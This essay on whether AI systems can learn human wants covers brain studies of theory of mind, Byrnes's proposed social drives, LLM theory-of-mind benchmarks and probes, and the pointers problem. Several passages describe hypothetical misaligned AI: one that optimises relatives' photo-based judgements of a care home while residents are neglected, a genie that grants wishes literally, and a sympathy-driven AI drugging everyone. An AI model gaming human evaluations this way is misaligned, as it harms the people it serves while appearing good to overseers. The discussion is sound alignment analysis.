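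But these labels are coarse. In the pooled results, the left TPJ cluster fills about 12.8 cubic centimetres, although some of that spread probably comes from combining different people's brains. According to the McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans* (2021), imaging captures the activity of many thousands of neurons at once. In the same article, Ziv Williams, a neurosurgeon who worked on the single-neuron study, warns that even neurons within a small area do very different things, and some have nothing to do with social reasoning.

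It is also unclear what each region contributes. *The neural representation of mental beliefs held by two agents* assumes that the TPJ helps people detach from their own view of a situation. People have to do this to recognise a false belief, but detaching doesn't tell them what the other person believes. In *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*, Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021) studied people who had to use knowledge that others lacked when making their own choices, but ignore it when predicting others. The medial frontal cortex appeared to be important for this. An AI will often know more than the person it is helping, so it would need a similar ability.

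Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, found that the right TPJ and the medial prefrontal cortex also become active when people track someone's beliefs spontaneously. This is encouraging for the pointing route, because builders want to capture the effortless judgements of everyday life as well as answers to test questions.

All of these studies concern beliefs. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex activity predicts the accuracy in estimating others' preferences* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to what Armstrong needs. Participants looked at a stranger's face for three seconds and then guessed how much that person would like various items. The guesses were better than chance, and more accurate guessing went with greater activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. At best, an AI could use this activity to decide how much to trust a guess. The finding doesn't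 show where the brain represents the guess, or how the brain gets from a face to a guess. The extra activity might also reflect effort or attention.

### Tom and the jar

Jamali and colleagues recorded single neurons in the same prefrontal region in patients who were awake while surgeons implanted electrodes for deep brain stimulation, mostly to treat tremor or Parkinson's disease. On the way to their target, the surgeons could hold five fine electrodes in place to record individual cells. The researchers recorded 212 neurons in 11 patients during the main task, and another 112 in four patients for further tests.

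The patients heard short stories and answered a question about each. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. Where does Tom think it is? In other stories, a photograph of the jar replaced Tom, or the jar stayed on the table after Tom left. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model, a decoder, to predict from a neuron's firing which type of question the patient was considering.

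Of the 212 neurons, 42 distinguished questions about beliefs from questions about physical facts, and 49 distinguished false beliefs from true ones. About five would have passed each test by chance. The table shows how well groups of neurons did.

| What the decoder had to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's belief or a physical fact | 83% | 50% |
| Another person's false belief or true belief | 78% | 50% |
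| An outdated or current physical fact, using the neurons that tracked others' beliefs | 50% | 50% |
| The patient's own imagined false or true belief, using neurons that tracked others' beliefs | 49% | 50% |
| The kind of item the belief was about | 64% | 50% |
| Four features of the question at once | 36% | 6.25% |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. The neurons would also have picked out outdated facts if they responded to any mismatch between past and present, and the patient's own false beliefs if they responded to false beliefs in general, but they did neither. In another control, Tom watched through a window as the jar moved, so his belief was true. The neurons' activity matched Tom's view of events with an accuracy of 77%.

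Accuracy on false and true beliefs was also lower when patients answered wrongly (56%) than when they answered correctly (72%). This suggests that the firing relates to the patient's judgement and not only to the words of the story.

These are strong results for so few patients, but the 83% and 78% come from neurons that had already passed the corresponding test individually, so they may be higher than a fresh sample would give. Jamali and colleagues also only recorded the neurons, and didn't switch any off to see whether the patients could still work out what Tom thought. They describe the cells as candidates that could support theory of mind.

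Preferences are harder to decode than beliefs because the correct answer is harder to establish, which also makes them harder to test for than rabbits. The researchers knew what Tom believed because they had written the stories, but they don't know what the smoker who is trying to quit wants. Researchers could still train a decoder to recognise when an observer *judges* that she wants to stop, using the observer's own report as the label. That would locate a judgement about her wants in the observer's brain, which is what pointing to the empathy module requires, but it would not show whether the judgement is right.

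### Reward signals

Armstrong's example of a pleasure centre suggests a different target, the brain's own signals of value. An essay in the magazine Asterisk notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel *reward-prediction errors*, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

error = reward received + γ × value expected from now on − value expected before

Here γ is the discount factor. The error is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse, and the learner uses it to adjust its expectations.

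Suppose someone expects an evening to have a value of 0 to her, and it turns out to have a value of 3. If nothing else changes, the prediction error is 3. The error is also 3 if she expects 4 and gets 7, but it is 0 if she expects 7 and gets 7. An AI that treated the signal as a measure of how much she likes her evenings would conclude that she is indifferent to the ones she reliably enjoys. To work out what she likes, it would also have to know what she expected.

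It also matters what a signal refers to. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Labelling the neurons "reward" would be correct, but the label would leave out that the reward is for matching a particular song and applies only during practice. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of its internal state and surroundings, so there may be no single pleasure centre to label.

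Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* proposes a definition that relies on this kind of research. He argues that the standard concept of preference is not enough, and defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, meaning its estimate of how much reward to expect. This would give researchers something physical to look for, but equating values with these representations is still a normative assumption. If the smoker's brain has learned to expect a lot of reward from cigarettes, then smoking is among her values, however sincerely she wants to quit. The definition could also count being a non-smoker among her values, but someone would have to decide how to weigh the two.

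### From a signal to a procedure

Even a perfect decoder for Tom's belief would not tell us how the patient worked it out. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to safe AI, uses three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr. The *computational* level is the problem the brain solves, such as working out where Tom will look. The *algorithmic* level is the steps and representations it uses, and the *implementation* level is how brain tissue carries them out. Jamali and colleagues found cells that take part and learned something about what those cells represent, but they didn't find the steps that lead from the story to the answer.

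At least two procedures would fit the data. The patient might apply a tacit rule that people think things are where they last saw them, or she might simulate Tom. Both procedures give the same answer about the jar and could produce the same activity in the recorded neurons. But they could give different answers in a new case, for example if Tom is forgetful or knows that you always tidy up. An AI that had only learned to recognise the finished answer would have no basis for predicting what the patient would say in these cases.

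A decoder can therefore help an AI consult a person but not copy her. Each new question would require scanning her brain or recording from electrodes in it, and it would usually be easier to ask her. Reading her brain is worthwhile only if it reveals something she can't or won't say. To copy her, the AI needs the whole process that leads from a situation to her judgement, including for situations that no one has recorded. Mineault and colleagues consider simulating the brain in full biophysical detail, which would reproduce this process without anyone having to understand it, but they think a complete simulation is probably many years away.

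### Training AI on brain recordings

Researchers could also let a learning system find the procedure. They record people's brain activity while showing them something, then train an AI model so that its internal activity resembles the recordings. Mineault and colleagues see this as a form of process supervision, which trains a model on the steps towards an answer as well as on the answer. They think it could be most useful where people find it hard to explain what they do, as with intuition about social interactions and emotional understanding.

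The best result in their survey comes from a team that fine-tuned, or further trained, three families of speech models using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The tuned models relied less on low-level features of sound, matched activity in the brain's language areas better, and consistently improved at tasks such as recognising speech and telling types of sentence apart. None of the tasks involved judging what someone wants. Mineault and colleagues call these results highly promising but don't say how large the gains were.

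Mineault and colleagues describe only one experiment that comes closer to social judgement. Researchers fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no effect. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data. As of 2024, they had not seen a clear demonstration that training on brain data improves a model in a way directly relevant to AI safety. They also knew of no attempt to fine-tune models on existing brain recordings of people playing games. They recommend recording brain activity while people play games that involve cooperation, deception or ethical choices, such as Diplomacy and poker.

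Getting enough data would be hard. Brain recordings are noisy, so Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. One project recorded people watching six seasons of the television series *Friends*, or about 50 hours. Jamali and colleagues, by contrast, recorded an average of about 12 neurons per session, and their patients answered around 144 questions.

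Mineault and colleagues also compare how much information different methods have extracted from human brains, using studies of devices that let people communicate or control a cursor with their brain activity.

| Method | Best reported rates, in bits per second |
|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | 6.6 to 13.3 |
| fMRI | 3.2 to 7.0 |
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp), spelling freely | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound | 0.09 |
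| Near-infrared light through the skull | 0.08 |

EEG reaches about 17 bits per second when people look at flickering patterns, but the signal mainly shows which pattern they are looking at, so it is less useful for training. For comparison, one estimate puts ordinary speech at 39 bits per second, while another puts the limit for a wide range of behaviour at 10 bits per second.

At the best fMRI rate, 50 hours of scanning would yield about 1.25 million bits. A person speaking at 39 bits per second could convey as much in about nine hours. The comparison is crude because the rates come from very different tasks, and a bit about someone's unspoken reaction may be more useful than a bit of conversation. But it explains why Mineault and colleagues want evidence that brain data adds something before anyone pays to collect it on a large scale. fMRI also needs special rooms, technicians and coolant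 for the magnets, so they see it as a way to test the idea and look to implanted electrodes and ultrasound for larger amounts of data. A thin film of electrodes has reached 45 bits per second, though not yet in humans.

### Building in the drives behind social feeling

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, wants to copy something simpler than the human capacity to judge others. According to the Asterisk essay, he divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts almost empty and builds a model of the world from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by evolution and supplies the rewards and reflexes that guide learning.

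If Byrnes is right, concepts such as regret and politeness form in the learning subsystem during a person's life, so evolution cannot have determined which neurons will hold them. Anyone who wanted to point to an empathy module might have to find it separately in each brain. The innate drives should be simpler and vary less from person to person.

The evidence is mixed on how much of theory of mind is learned. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* cites a study of 1,116 five-year-old twins in which ability depended more on environment than on genes, and a smaller study of three-year-olds that found some genetic influence. Twin studies only explain differences between children, so they would miss anything that all children inherit.

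Byrnes also has to explain how fixed drives can respond to learned concepts. The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, yet someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires feels ashamed. He proposes circuits called *Thought Assessors*, each of which learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem. For example, a baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. The assessor for laughter receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and keeps its connections to those that help it predict laughter. As the child learns more, these come to include neurons that represent jokes and awkward moments, which can then trigger laughter too. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such assessors.

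Some findings fit this account. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which we would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. Other researchers have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. But these findings don't show that the human hypothalamus contains a drive for sympathy, or how such a drive would work. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic to Byrnes, calls the theory far from validated in its details and says testing it would likely take large brain-mapping projects.

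Byrnes would write versions of the useful drives into an AI's reward function, and he concentrates on two. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant when others feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. He thinks that this drive alone could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. *Approval Reward* makes it satisfying to be someone others would approve of, and he attributes pride, honesty and respect for other people's preferences to it. He hopes that Approval Reward would restrain Sympathy Reward at some balance of the two, but he claims only that this might work. He would leave out other human drives, such as bloodlust and the pursuit of status.

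An AI that consults a human observer about the smoker gets a judgement, such as "she wants to stop", and acts on it. Byrnes's AI would instead learn for itself what makes her feel better or worse and what she would approve of, and its drives would make it care. Its programmers would have to decide how much her enjoyment tonight counts against her distress next month, or leave this to the balance between the drives. Byrnes's proposal is therefore mainly about giving an AI the right motives, and the AI would still need some way to understand people.

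A summary of Byrnes's work recommended copying the brain's algorithms for working out what others think and feel. One reader objected that any AI that predicts people well will have to learn to do this anyway. The reader saw a stronger case for copying the tendency to be moved by another person's feelings, because prediction doesn't require it. Copying the human way of understanding people might still help an AI handle new situations as humans do.

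Byrnes agreed that someone can model a person much as they would model a car engine. A couple of people with autism had told him that learning to understand others felt like this, and he thought they were excellent at it. He added that knowing how someone feels doesn't determine how an observer reacts. Another person's sadness can make the observer sad or gleeful, and Byrnes didn't know how the brain produces one reaction rather than the other.

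A capable AI will probably learn to predict people without help from neuroscience, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it could predict every cigarette the smoker will light without treating any of them as a mistake. Sympathy Reward would supply part of what is missing by singling out the smoker's feelings as what matters, but only if the AI can connect the reward to the right things in its model of the world. Byrnes thinks humans do this with innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and other signs of a fellow human. He worries that an AI's version could miss some people, or lead it to spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

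## Can labelled examples or a language model take the place of the brain?

An AI's builders could show it many of the judgments that the human empathy module produces and let it work out what they have in common. They might then not need to find the module in anyone's brain. People express these judgments all the time in conversation, novels and paid labelling work, and language models learn from enormous amounts of this material. Researchers disagree about how many examples an AI would need, and about whether a model trained on them can do more than predict what people would say.

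### Learning what "flooping" means

In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong argued that humans' shared empathy module comes from evolution, not pure logic, so if humans met aliens, each side would probably misjudge the other's motives, however much information it had. The reader steve2152 replied that nobody needs a special module to learn what a doorknob is, and that the same is true of motivation.

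He imagined a new factory worker who follows an experienced colleague around. A few times a day, the colleague says that the Big Machine is "flooping" again, hits it, and says she thinks that fixed it. She never defines the word, but the new worker gradually notices that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt and a gear out of place. The worker ends up with a usable concept, although in some borderline cases neither of them could say whether the machine is flooping.

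On this view, aliens could learn about human wants in the same way. Someone would give them plenty of unlabelled information about people, including videos, and a few examples labelled "wants to take a walk", then others labelled "wants to braid their hair" and "wants to be accepted". Eventually they would form the general concept of wanting. Steve2152 expected their concept to match the human one in ordinary cases, even if their motives and biases were nothing like ours, as long as they divided up the world in a roughly similar way. He also pointed out that people can recognise motives without empathy. For example, a prison guard who dehumanises the prisoners can still tell when one is trying to escape.

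Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, while motives are interpretations that observers put on an agent. Steve2152 accepted the theorem but thought it was about a different task. The theorem shows that there is no best way to split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. This didn't surprise him, because he thought people don't fit that description. The everyday concept of wanting doesn't require such a split. A learner only has to group cases the way people do.

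Armstrong's later writing gives this reply some support. In *Dehumanisation errors* (2020), he asked how anyone can be mistaken about another person's motives if motives are only interpretations. He answered that human theories of mind agree closely enough to form a rough universal one, and that an error is a departure from it. By that definition, an alien that applied the word "wants" exactly as people do would make no errors, however it had learned to.

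Both therefore accept that an AI needs labels, but they differ on how many it needs and how subtle the labels must be. Ten yes-or-no labels can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns, so they can't single out one concept from more than 1,024 candidates. A learner that can pick up a concept from ten labels must already be inclined to group cases in roughly the human way. Steve2152 made a similar point himself. The more labels there are, the less the learner's own inclinations matter, and with an astronomical number of labels it could look up each case in a table. Armstrong thinks a different kind of mind would lack the inclination to group wants as humans do. When another reader objected that traders had managed to deal with people from distant civilisations, Armstrong replied that all humans think very similarly compared with the full range of possible minds.

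The labels can also depend on a theory of mind. One of steve2152's example rules was that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. Whoever applies this rule needs a theory of mind to judge whether the speaker is drunk, joking or under pressure.

### Whose judgement goes into the examples?

Programmers who train a clickbait detector have to judge whether many people will click on each headline and whether those people will really want to read the article. The website's records can confirm the first judgement but not the second. Suppose a headline for a slide show of celebrities' kitchens and a headline for a report on a famine are each clicked by 8% of the people who see them. The programmers will probably label the slide show as clickbait, but some of its readers may have enjoyed it more than anything else they read that day. The programmers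 could check how long people stay on each page, but they would then have to decide whether leaving quickly means disappointment.

Armstrong observed that this work feels to the programmers like debugging or making sensible modelling choices. He advised them to check whether people's judgements on the topic diverge a lot. He also warned that such systems do badly outside typical situations, by which he meant situations involving familiar kinds of minds. He considers the *Star Trek* universe more typical than seventh-century China, because its characters are slight variations on modern people.

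Armstrong later worked on extending concepts beyond the examples that define them. A podcast episode, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), gives the example of an AI that has learned to recognise hot dogs in pictures and is then shown a new combination of sausage and bread. When the concept is what people want, more labels from everyday life may not help much, because people who agree about all the everyday cases can still disagree about moral dilemmas or what a perfect society would be like. Their everyday judgements therefore fit more than one way of extending the concept to new cases.

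### "Take it as roughly true"

In 2021, Armstrong suggested a way to supply many labels at once. He wrote in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that if an AI already understood human concepts, its builders might only need to tell it to "look through this collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true". For example, price data can't show whether anchoring is a mistake, but psychologists have classified it as a bias. An AI that accepted their research would treat anchoring and many other biases as mistakes. The instruction is short because the information is in the research and in the AI's ability to read it.

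A reader asked Armstrong whether he, who understands human concepts, would arrive at the right assumptions by this method. He said no, but he expected the method to come much closer than other approaches and thought it might be refined. Another reader doubted that psychologists can predict behaviour well, and noted that simple statistical systems sometimes reveal more about people than they know about themselves. Armstrong wanted the research to help an AI interpret behaviour that it could already predict, so this objection misses his purpose.

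A more serious difficulty is the word "roughly". An AI could know that people often misjudge how much they will use an exercise bicycle and still not know whether a particular woman regrets buying hers. It would also have to decide which findings to discount and whom to believe when psychologists disagree. Someone with a human theory of mind has a sense of which findings are plausible, and an AI would need something similar.

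### A library of unintended labels

Armstrong's suggestion depended on an AI that could read psychology as a person does. Language models have since made it possible to test how well an AI can do this. They learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, much of it about people interpreting one another. A novelist writes that a character knew at once she had made a mistake, and a reviewer complains that he bought a blender out of guilt. Such sentences work as labels for an AI, although nobody wrote them for that purpose.

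Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't prevent a language model from learning to give human verdicts. The theorem is about an observer who sees only what people do and makes no assumptions about what it means, while a language model is also trained on millions of human interpretations. However, learning to predict what people write about wants doesn't require assuming that any of it is true. Someone makes that assumption when they treat the model's answer as a judgement about what a person wants.

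A language model might do three things with a verdict such as "she wants to stop smoking". It might predict that people would give this verdict, represent the verdict internally in a form that its builders can find and use, or act on it when helping her. Predicting verdicts well doesn't guarantee that builders can find them inside the model, and a model could represent them perfectly without acting on them.

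### How well do models predict human verdicts?

Early tests gave conflicting results. GPT-3 understood some stories about false beliefs correctly, but failed when Ullman (2023) changed them in ways that seem trivial to people. As late as 2024, Hewson wrote in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* that AI systems probably could not infer other people's mental states. But the leading models now match human performance on many tests of theory of mind, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

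De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report some of the best scores in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason step by step before answering. All four got full marks on simple false-belief stories like the one about Tom and the jar. GPT-5 also got full marks on stories involving lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs. In 2023, most models did worse than children aged seven to ten on some of these tests.

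De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. The models handled most of them well, but nearly all of the models failed on two types. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the room, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude identified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. But the flower is apparently in plain view, so Adu would see it as soon as he came back. All the models scored zero on stories like this. On the other type, GPT-5 got half marks and the rest got none.

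De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. This agrees with research described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes many errors on Ullman's tasks to a poor grasp of how the world works rather than a failure to represent beliefs. Spelling out the physical consequences of a change removes many of these errors. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a related weakness in dialogues about a shared task. The models tracked each speaker's beliefs consistently, but often attributed beliefs that didn't fit the speakers' surroundings. These findings suggest that models may have the concept of a belief, but they are less reassuring about relying on the models' verdicts, since a wrong verdict does the same harm whatever caused it.

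De Haan and colleagues also tested Claude with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it as containing Nike shoes. Claude answered that when Jake read the label, he would believe there were shoes inside. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps models find correct answers more reliably, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind.

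### Do the verdicts fit together?

Models may have seen many stories like these in training, so high scores could partly reflect familiarity. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tried to avoid this problem with a game for two copies of a model. Each copy gets a profession, and both see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. Suppose one player is a gardener and the other a surgeon, and the words are "tulip", "scalpel", "gloves" and "house". (The example is only for illustration.)

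| What the players know about each other | Word they should both pick |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Gloves, which suits both |
| Only the gardener knows the other's profession | Scalpel, because the surgeon has no reason to pick anything else |
| Neither knows the other's profession | House, because it has nothing to do with either |

Both players also know who knows what. Players who picked at random would both choose the right word one time in sixteen, or about 6%. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to 100% both when each player knew the other's profession and when only one did. When only one knew, most models succeeded 20 to 30% of the time. They usually failed because the player who knew more didn't allow for the other's ignorance. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other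 player's knowledge. At least one player usually picked the word that went with its own profession.

The game shows that a high score on standard stories doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it knows about other minds. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and graded the models' reasoning, and its own associations between words may have given it an advantage. Rocca and colleagues worked out the correct words by analysing the game, so the scores don't show how the models compare with human players.

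Most of these tests concern knowledge and beliefs, but an AI that helps people needs to understand their wants even more. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested the model on both beliefs and wants with two puzzles. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He has beliefs about what is inside, likes or dislikes each fruit, and has to choose a container. In the other, someone at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, and genres replace the fruits. Every situation in one puzzle has a counterpart in the other, so a model with a general understanding of minds should give similar answers in both.

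Within each puzzle, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that takes costs, beliefs and desires into account. But its predictions in one puzzle correlated at only 0.48 with those in the other. The correlation was 0.78 when it had to infer the character's beliefs from his actions, and 0.18 when it had to infer his desires. After explaining an action by a character's desires and beliefs, it also often failed to predict that action for someone with those same desires and beliefs.

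This is evidence against a general theory of mind in GPT-4o, and the weakness on desires is especially important for value learning. But Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other models to do similarly, but progress on other tests gives some reason to doubt this. The two puzzles also aren't perfectly equivalent, since waiting 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. We also don't know how consistent people would be, because Muchovej and colleagues deliberately avoided using human answers as the standard.

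### Knowing what someone thinks and using it

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured separately whether models can identify a mental state and whether they can use it. A story like those it used might describe a shopper who picks up a carton of milk and has no way of telling that it has gone sour. The model is then asked whether he knows the milk is sour, whether he will pay for it or complain, and, if he pays, whether that is reasonable.

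Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, identified the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time, but it predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and correctly judged whether the behaviour was reasonable only 26.2% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model may have been answering as if the character knew everything the reader knew, even though it had just answered that the character did not.

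Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions to 63.2%. Adding a small amount of training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. So the model could often use the information when something drew its attention to it. Other forms of help had mixed effects. Showing the model solved examples raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14%.

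Saxena and colleagues tested only three models, all fairly small and available to download, and the gap varied a lot. It was small on one of the other tests, and on another, one model was better at using mental states than at identifying them. Larger models may have less trouble. Still, the experiment shows why it isn't enough to ask a model what someone wants, because it could answer that the smoker wants to quit and then plan her weekend assuming she will want cigarettes.

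That would be a failure of inference, but a model could also infer everything correctly and still not act accordingly. Saxena and colleagues asked only about characters in stories, so they didn't test what a model does when it is acting for someone. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models which correctly predict people's mental states in words don't always behave in line with those predictions.

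### Finding beliefs inside a model

Language models have one great advantage over brains as something to point to. Jamali and colleagues could only record neurons, but researchers can change any part of a language model's internal activity and run the model again to see what happens.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with short stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers suspected that the model marks each character, container and drink as coming first or second in the story. When it reads the question, it works out that the answer is the second drink, and only then looks back for the word "coffee".

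To test this, they ran the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They then copied the internal activity at the end of the question from this run into the original run. When they copied it from a late layer, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activity already contained the word. When they copied it from a middle layer, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is what their theory predicts, because the copied activity meant "the first drink" and the first drink in the original story was beer.

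This is much more than anyone has learned from brain recordings about how a person works out what someone else believes. It gives researchers some structured white-box access, because they know what certain parts of the model's activity mean and can confirm it by experiment. They found the same method in three models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and also studied how it changes when one character can see what the other does. But they examined only stories that the models had already answered correctly, so the results show how the models succeed but don't measure how often they do.

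Other researchers have trained *probes*, simple programs that read a model's internal activity much as a decoder reads neurons. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that parts of a video-processing model represent what a character believes separately from what an all-knowing observer would believe. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes similar probes in two small language models. When the researchers pushed the models' activity in the direction a probe had identified, the models' answers changed, even on tasks the probe hadn't been trained for. But while the representations of the actual facts were fairly stable, those of other people's beliefs shifted with changes in wording that should have made no difference, so a pointer to them would not be very reliable.

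All these studies located beliefs about simple facts, such as what is in a cup. Researchers could also look for wants by training a probe on stories in which people agree about what a character wants. This would be far easier than scanning observers' brains, because a model can process a million stories, far more than a person could read in a scanner. Like a decoder for an observer's brain, the probe would locate a judgment about what the character wants without showing that the judgment is correct.

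### When the labeller can't see what matters

Even where people agree, their verdicts may leave out things they care about but didn't notice. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI might try to learn someone's values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters and draws his attention to it, he probably won't notice it in the pictures, and will rank that world about as highly as one without a genocide.

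Suppose an AI is choosing between two ways to run a care home, and relatives judge them from photographs. The first gives the residents a good life, worth, say, 5, and also looks like a 5. The second neglects them but tidies up before every photograph, so it is worth −10 but looks like a 6. The relatives will rank the second plan higher, so an AI that predicts their rankings perfectly will choose it. More labels of the same kind will only make it more confident. *The pointers problem distilled* describes such an AI as optimising people's estimates of their values instead of the values themselves.

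The relatives care about how the residents feel, which they can only infer. Statisticians call such things *latent variables*. Wentworth argues that most of what people value is of this kind, and that this makes it hard to point to. A latent variable belongs to a person's own picture of the world and may not correspond to anything in the AI's more accurate picture, as when someone wants her late grandmother's spirit to be at peace. People may also never have worked out what they think about the variable. One reader of Wentworth's essay added that researchers shouldn't impose a general method for translating between the two pictures, because people have preferences about how to translate.

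A language model makes part of this easier. It has learned the words people use for things they can't see, such as loneliness and neglect, so its builders could ask it what the relatives would say if they had lived in the care home for a month. The answer would be much more useful than a ranking of photographs. But it would be a prediction of a judgment nobody has made, and there may be no labels to check it against.

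### Have language models solved half the problem?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made one part of the problem look much easier than many people had expected. He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long worked on the dangers of very capable AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written about a man who wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building. A genie might grant this by throwing her out, because the wish leaves out nearly everything the man cares about.

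Barnett distinguished an AI's understanding of human values from *value identification*, which means having a function that people can consult to learn how good any described outcome is. An AI can understand human values without giving people access to that knowledge, and getting an AI to care about what the function returns is a separate task. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, but he argued that its researchers had also expected value identification to be hard. He quoted Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions and usually does what people mean. Barnett expected that builders would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get a judgement about as reliable as an average person's.

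Barnett also quoted Soares, who gave a different account of what people used to think. As Soares remembered it, people had expected an AI to learn what it needed to know by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, and had thought the hard part was making it care. He didn't particularly recall anyone arguing that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI. MIRI had earlier illustrated the problem of making an AI care with contraception. People know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't object to contraceptives because of it. In the same way, an AI could know exactly what its builders intended and have no desire to do it.

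The difficulty of making an AI care about human values doesn't refute Barnett, because he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He also argued that a function people can consult would make the remaining task easier. An AI would only have to care about "whatever this function returns", which is a much simpler target than everything humans value. We would then point the AI to the language model instead of the brain. One reader who reviewed the debate thought that Barnett had identified a real change of mind. In 2007, people had assumed that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone before it was useful. By 2023, a language model could extract them approximately.

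Barnett's standard of an average person's judgement works well for the burning building, where nearly everyone would give the same answer. But people disagree about the smoker. A function that returns a single number would hide that disagreement, and someone would have to decide whose view the number should reflect.

An AI also needs a motive to act on such judgements. Hewson proposed training an AI to maximise the sum of all future rewards of everyone it knows of. Since the AI can't observe other people's rewards, he assumed that they resemble its own. This assumption often works for humans because they have similar minds, but an AI that doesn't enjoy food or fear death would have little basis for estimating people's rewards.

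A year later, Barnett regretted some careless wording but stood by his main point. Earlier writers had imagined an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal completely literally, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as their users intended. This is evidence about what models do as well as what they know, but it comes mostly from ordinary requests. One critic expected the old problem to return as systems become more powerful, because an AI that searches much harder for the best outcome needs a much more accurate description of what "best" means. Relying on the relatives' verdicts may do no harm when there are only two plans for the care home, but if an AI can consider a million plans, some will probably look wonderful in photographs and be terrible to live in.

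## Why combine the two routes, and how would the work be divided?

Labels take work to collect, while a written rule takes almost no effort to apply but may be wrong about many people. Builders who combine the two can use the rule to reduce the number of labels they need, and use the labels to choose between the possibilities that the rule leaves open. The example of the woman who chose coffee over tea, the bus over the bicycle and television over a book can illustrate how much labeling this avoids and what its drawbacks are.

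### One rule and one label

Her three choices fit eight combinations of wants and mistakes. Each label, such as "the bus was a mistake", halves that number, so an AI that has only labels needs three of them. If its builders write down the rule that a person makes mistakes either always or never, only two combinations remain. Either she wants the three things she chose, or she wants tea, the bicycle and the book. One label on any of the three decisions is enough to tell which is true. With 1,000 decisions, the AI would need 1,000 labels without the rule and only one with it.

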